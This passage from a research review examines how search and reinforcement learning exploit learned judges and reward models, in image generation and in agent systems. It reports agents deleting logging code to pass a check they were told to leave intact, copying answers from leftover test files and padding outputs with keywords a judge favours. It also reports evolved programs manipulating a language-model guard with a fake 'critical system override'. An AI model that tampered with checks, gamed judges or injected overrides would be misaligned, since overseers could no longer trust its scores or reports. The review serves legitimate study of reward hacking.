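| DAV | Search, then training on what it finds | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

DRaFT and DAS are the fairest pair to compare because they reached the same aesthetic score. ImageReward scores fell sharply under DRaFT and rose under DAS. The true difference is probably larger, because Lee and colleagues evaluated DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before severe overoptimization. However, results for those two methods varied widely across the three runs, and the check was ImageReward, another model, rather than human ratings.

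The last row complicates the idea that changing the weights causes the damage. DAV also trains the model, yet it reached the highest aesthetic score in the table with ImageReward slightly above its original level. DAV searches for a varied set of high-scoring images and then trains the model to produce all of them, while ordinary reinforcement learning such as DDPO tends to concentrate on one successful kind. So the damage may depend more on how narrowly a method concentrates its outputs than on whether it updates the weights.

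Another possible explanation is access to the reward model's gradients. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that methods using these gradients often produced over-detailed images with fine noise, and suggests that they exploit rewards more readily because they can follow the gradient directly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiments, training with gradients from a smoothed reward model improved other quality measures along with the target score, instead of making them worse.

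Direct access to gradients can't fully explain the speed of exploitation, though, because reinforcement learning exploits image rewards without it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic, flawed images with high scores across a wide range of rewards. In one example from *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160 and colors became far too saturated. The explanation is again how GRPO weighs rewards. When all the images in a group have nearly the same score, dividing by the tiny spread in scores turns a meaningless difference into a strong training signal.

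MAP-Elites has a similar weakness, since it replaces an elite for any improvement in score, however small. Requiring a minimum margin would be a simple precaution, although it would also block real but small improvements.

Reducing exploitation doesn't always require slowing the optimizer down. *GARDO* (2025) describes a selective KL penalty that uses disagreement among several reward models as a sign of uncertainty. With this penalty, training raised the proxy score about as fast as it did without one, but did much better on measures it hadn't optimized. This is further reason to distinguish how fast a score rises from how fast quality falls.

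### Search without changing the weights

Selection can exploit a scorer even when the generator's weights are frozen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept an image generator fixed and searched over its starting noise. When they selected images for an aesthetic score, that score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while a measure of how well the images matched their prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.69. When they selected for prompt match instead, the aesthetic score fell. They call this "verifier hacking", but it was mild, and a language model that graded the images on several qualities gave both selected sets higher grades than unselected images.

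On prompts that tested specific details, selecting for the aesthetic score did more damage. Choosing the best of 64 images lowered accuracy on textures from 0.63 to 0.58, probably because the aesthetic score ignores the prompt.

Ma and colleagues also compared best-of-n with a local search that starts from one noise pattern, tries small changes and keeps the best. The local search resembles what happens inside one cell of an archive. They argue that best-of-n reaches a judge's biases faster because it can draw from anywhere, while local search has to improve a mediocre start. Best-of-n did reach higher proxy scores with every judge they tried, but it also got the highest marks from the independent grader each time. At budgets of about 100 images, best-of-n was better at finding good images, and local search gave no extra protection against exploiting the judge.

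Jajal and colleagues' experiments include a clearer case of exploitation by evolution. When the reward was a small image file, one of their evolution strategies cut the best file size to 18 kilobytes, about half the genetic algorithm's best. Many of the images left out important parts of the prompt. This strategy optimized a distribution of solutions, as Qiu and colleagues' method does, so optimizing a distribution does not guarantee protection against exploitation. Averaging the reward over nearby solutions protects only against exploits that small changes destroy, whereas a blank picture and most pictures like it all make small files.

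The space a method searches may matter as much as the method. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that optimizing pixels or starting noise directly tends to raise the reward through changes that mean nothing to a viewer. Most archive searches that use a language model change a text's ideas and sentences, which makes such exploits rarer but doesn't prevent smooth, empty prose.

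### Whether diversity protects

An archive's demand for variety may not slow exploitation, even though a single trick can't fill the archive, because the measure of variety is itself a proxy that an optimizer can exploit. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward that summed quality and diversity. Their first version for math problems rewarded a correct final answer and measured diversity across several complete responses. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text that made its responses look different from each other.

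Chen and colleagues avoided this by having a reward model score the whole response, so that irrelevant text would lower the score. Trained this way, the model solved 91.2% of problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 87.9% when trained without the diversity term, and its accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed. They list the dependence on a reward model as a limitation, because it gives up the exact check that makes math a convenient task.

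The choice of diversity measure also made a difference. In a simple test, the model had to recommend a city to visit. When Chen and colleagues measured diversity by the average distance between responses, two cities dominated the recommendations. This can happen because the average stays high when responses form two tight clusters that are far apart. If four responses consist of two identical pairs, for example, four of the six distances are still large.

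Their preferred measure is the determinant of a table of similarities between the responses. For two responses with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. With more responses, the determinant is 0 as soon as any two are identical, so clusters of responses no longer score well. With this measure, the model recommended a much wider range of cities. But the similarities still came from a fixed embedding model, which can also rate texts as dissimilar when they differ only in worthless ways.

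An archive that sorts stories by their embeddings can be exploited the same way. A search could take one overrated story, attach a different irrelevant ending to each copy, and fill many cells with stories that readers would consider the same. The judge might lower the copies' scores if it reads the complete text and penalizes padding. If it scores mainly the plot, the demand for variety would speed up exploitation by rewarding the search for copying one overrated story into new cells.

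Cells that represent differences people care about are harder to exploit. For example, moving a story from a village to the sea without ruining it takes some real writing. But cells only force the search to vary the traits that define them, so stories with the same twist ending might still win every cell.

### When each method is likely to be faster

Gradient training probably needs fewer judge calls than selection to exploit a flaw that is common from the start when most honest attempts fail. Each success then has a large effect on the policy, which can apply what it learns to every prompt at once. In selection with a large archive, the flaw spreads more slowly because it has to take over thousands of cells separately. Access to the reward model's gradients should widen gradient training's lead in a long run, but prompted language models reached through an outside service don't offer it.

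Archive search probably exploits a flaw in the judge faster than gradient training does when the flaw is rare but earns a very high score, when offspring usually inherit it, and when the archive is small or its elites are weak. Keeping the top scorer in each cell and never rescoring it both make the exploitation worse. These predictions rest on the mechanics of the two methods and on invented numbers, so they are much less certain than the finding about exposure in GRPO.

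In the image experiments, search with frozen weights lost less quality than reinforcement learning or reward gradients at equal proxy scores, and sometimes gained quality. But those searches were short and stayed near what the generator would normally produce. An archive that breeds from its winners for thousands of generations has no such limit, and it could lose the advantage as it moves away from ordinary artifacts. A fair test would give GRPO and MAP-Elites the same judge and generator, then ask people to compare outputs that the judge had scored equally. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to expect selection to exploit the judge less than gradient training does in short searches, but extending that expectation to long searches is a guess.

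## Observed exploitation in agent systems that evolve against language-model judges

Builders of working systems haven't compared selection with gradient training against the same judge either, but some have described what happened when they ran a search. Their accounts are case reports, mostly without controls, and some of the failures were discovered only by accident.

### Keywords that satisfied a judge

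Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running a system in which one language model rewrites the instructions that another follows as an agent, mostly for reviewing contracts. After each rewrite, the agent works through a set of cases, and language models judge much of its work. The system keeps the new instructions if the pass rate hasn't fallen. It maintains a single current prompt rather than an archive, so the search resembles the search within one cell of MAP-Elites.

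In some of the tests, the agent had to flag improper contract clauses and explain its decisions. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the agent's instructions so that it surrounded every explanation with stock phrases full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems. The record of earlier rewrites had not pointed the optimizer towards these terms.

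This is score inflation, and there is no sign that quality fell. The true size of the effect is hard to estimate. The test sets used to score explanations have at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases that small gives both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures probably cover different cases. Wahi also describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, the added keywords helped some good explanations pass as well as disguising poor ones.

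The trick spread quickly because an edited prompt affects every answer the agent gives. In that respect, prompt optimization is more like training a policy than filling an archive.

### A judge overfitted before the search began

Another judge in Wahi's report scored code quality from 1 to 5. An optimizer had repeatedly rewritten this judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to those of senior engineers. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the judge exactly matched the engineers' scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it agreed with the reference scores 51.9% of the time.

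These percentages are 12 of 15 and 28 of 54 directories. If the judge scored the tuning directories the same way both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. With the original, untuned instructions, it had matched 25 of all 54, so tuning raised the total by only three.

Tuning a judge also optimizes a proxy, in this case agreement with a small sample of human scores. Some versions of the instructions will fit that sample by luck, and the optimizer keeps them. A designer who saw only the 80% agreement would expect the judge to disagree with people about one artifact in five, but on new code it might disagree about more than half. The search would then start with many more errors to exploit than the designer had planned for. Only a baseline of unselected artifacts, like the one Langevin and colleagues used for molecules, would separate this initial disagreement from what the search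 added.

The drop from 80% to 51.9% probably overstates the overfitting. Engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories. A language model labeled the other 39, and its scores had been within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If all the scores were whole numbers, up to 30% of its labels could have been a point off, in which case even a judge that always agreed with the engineers would have matched only about 70% of them.

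Exact agreement also counts harmless errors as disagreements, such as a constant extra point, which doesn't change the ranking. But some of the errors Wahi describes would change it. One service had a memory leak that would crash it under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, while the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. A search could easily produce more code that is tidy but broken.

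Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide didn't improve agreement on the full set. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 23 directories to 28, without any change to the guide.

### Three systems that keep a population

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs and stores them in a database based partly on MAP-Elites. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that proposes and refines scientific hypotheses.

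| System | What varies | What scores it | Whether the scorer changes | Independent check | Exploitation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Code written by the user, with optional language-model grades | Fixed in a run; users can revise it between runs | Proofs for some results | Loopholes in approximate checks; manipulation of a language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents' own code | Programming tests | No | Other models and another set of tests | None in the main runs; log tampering in a side experiment |
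| Co-Scientist | Research hypotheses | A language model that compares them | Ratings depend on a changing pool of rivals | Blinded experts and laboratory tests | None |

Only Co-Scientist relies mainly on a language model's judgments. The Darwin Gödel Machine also applies weaker selection than MAP-Elites. Its archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, however badly it scores, and the score only affects how often an agent becomes a parent. An agent that cheats therefore can't displace one that doesn't, but it can have more offspring.

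### Tampering with tests and logs

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes exploiting an evaluator's preferences and blind spots from interfering with the tests, logs or tools around it. The keyword trick is an example of exploiting the evaluator. Many of the more dramatic reports describe interference, so they provide little evidence about whether a search would exploit a judge's preferences.

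Zhang and colleagues saw log tampering when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from making up tool calls. The underlying model sometimes wrote out a command and its results as plain text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the program record special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating a tool call. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found no imitated calls.

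The researchers found that hiding the checking functions from the agents made such cheating less frequent but did not prevent it.

In early runs of Wahi's system, agents found files left over from previous tests and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts. Without file access, agents with the same instructions passed 68.1%. Better isolation solves this problem, but it doesn't stop agents from exploiting a judge that gives higher scores for certain keywords, because an agent can put those keywords in the text it is supposed to write. Tampering is mainly a concern when the artifacts are programs or agents that can act, since a story in an archive can't delete a log.

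The clearest loss of quality in the report came from a software bug, not from either kind of exploitation. The bug had reversed some human labels, so an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses appeared to be making mistakes. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The agent's agreement with the labels rose as its work got worse, even though the judge had applied the labels faithfully.

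### Programs that learned to manipulate a language model

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In two side experiments, they let the evolved programs query a cheap language model whose answers affected the programs' scores.

One was a guessing game in which the model was given a hidden mathematical function and told not to reveal it. The programs found wordings that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs then competed on how fast they could extract it. The researchers fixed this by restricting the model's answers to "yes" or "no".

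The other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors. One door hides $110, one hides $100, and one hides nothing. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

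Within minutes, the search found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83 because the models often got confused by questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wordings raised the score to $94. Later strategies used outright manipulation, including a fake system error that scored $103. The final strategy scored a perfect $110 by announcing a "critical system override", ordering the guard to tell the truth and asking where the prize was.

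The last strategy solves the puzzle less well than the first, since a guard who kept lying would send the program to the wrong door. If the gold score is the average prize against guards who follow their rules, the search started with a perfect solution and replaced it as the proxy score rose from $83 to $110. Nobody measured that gold score, but this is the closest any of these reports comes to overoptimization against a language model.

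The guards were players in a game and didn't judge quality, so the experiment doesn't directly test a judge. But an interestingness judge also reads text that the search produced, and a story could contain a sentence aimed at the judge instead of the reader. Limiting the judge to "yes" or "no" wouldn't prevent this, because the guards' answers were already that simple. A stronger model would probably ignore such a crude override, but it might not ignore a subtler appeal.

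### Research ideas in a tournament

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose. A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match. Gottweis and colleagues divided the running time for each of 203 research goals into ten equal stages. The ratings of the best hypotheses rose from stage to stage, and on a harder subset of 15 goals they showed no sign of leveling off.

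A rising rating shows only that the language model prefers the later hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist doesn't optimize the rating directly, but tournament results do influence how it writes new hypotheses. Its hypotheses eventually outrated the "best guess" solutions of human experts, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because the experts' solutions had not been repeatedly revised against the same judge.

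The independent checks are more convincing. Experts who didn't know which AI system had produced which hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact across 11 problems. Laboratory tests also supported some of its proposals, including drugs for a type of leukemia, although scientists had taken part in that work throughout. So any exploitation of the judge wasn't severe enough to stop the system from producing good hypotheses. But the experts didn't compare hypotheses from different stages of a run, so we can't tell from their ratings whether quality peaked partway through.

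Other research systems use similar tournaments. *EvoScientist* (2026) picks ideas by Elo ratings based on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. *EvoSci* (2026) evaluates its ideas partly by showing a language model two at a time and telling it that a leading conference accepted one and rejected the other. A forced choice like this can be harder to exploit than a score, because an idea has to beat a rival that may contain the same tricks. But the model can't reject both ideas, so a tournament produces a winner even if every idea in it is worthless.

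The search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) runs each idea as an experiment instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. In every round, some proposals build on ideas that beat a baseline, and the rest explore new ones. The search therefore judges ideas by their results on a chosen measure rather than by how good they sound, but that measure can still leave out much of what makes research worthwhile.

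### Failures that leave no record

None of these reports establishes how often exploitation happens. Wahi counted 13 occasions in about 50 iterations when automatic checks blocked or reversed a change, but only five of them resemble cheating or a broken test. Six were ordinary drops in the pass rate, and two were edits that added too many examples. The keyword trick isn't among the 13, and a check for falling pass rates could not have caught it, because the trick raised the pass rate.

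Detection can depend on luck. The copied answers were discovered because one test case had a faulty expected answer that an agent could only have given by copying. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This works against copying, but there is no equivalent check for agents that exploit a judge's taste, because no score from a judge is high enough to be suspicious by itself.

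Published results also tend to come after the scorer has been repaired. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Each discarded scorer may have failed in an instructive way, but a paper about the final results is unlikely to count those failures. Papers about the dangers of judges may bias the evidence the other way by collecting the worst cases.

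The reports also don't show how exploitation grows with search. They typically give scores from before and after the search, or describe one striking agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached a perfect score through exploitation in two steps, which shows that exploitation can come early, but one run can't show whether it becomes more common later.

### Whether exact checks explain the clean reports

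Some searches had no reported exploitation, and exact checks plausibly explain some of these cases. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half values before testing it. The test then checked exactly whether the solution multiplied matrices correctly, so persuasive writing could not influence the result.

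Even an exact check is an incomplete proxy for the request if it covers too few cases. Georgiev and colleagues found that some programs exploited checks that tested a condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, at only a limited set of points. In another problem, they asked for a way to tile square grids of any size, but the check, though it made no errors, scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. The search found optimal tilings for those sizes and had mixed results on other sizes.

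The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine fall between these cases. Its best agent went from solving 20% to 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The same agent solved 28.9% of a second set of tasks it had never trained on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the one evolved on that set. This is good evidence of real improvement. Transfer was much weaker for the agent evolved on the second set, which solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. This may reflect specialization and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent exploited the tests.

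Held-out tasks provide weaker evidence against exploitation when the same language model scores both them and the training tasks. In Wahi's largest test, an optimized prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases (nine cases) and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases (two cases). The similar gains suggest that the improvement didn't come from memorizing the training cases. But wording that the judge favors would raise both pass rates, so the result can't rule out that the prompt exploits the judge's preferences.

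Exact checks can't fully explain the lack of reported exploitation, because Co-Scientist's tournament has no such checks and its paper reports no exploitation either. Low search pressure may account for other cases, such as OMNI-EPIC, whose judge rarely rejected anything. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence that no exploitation occurred when the judge is a language model, because an overrated hypothesis can pass for a good one until someone spends months testing it in a laboratory, whereas an invalid construction fails as soon as someone checks it properly.
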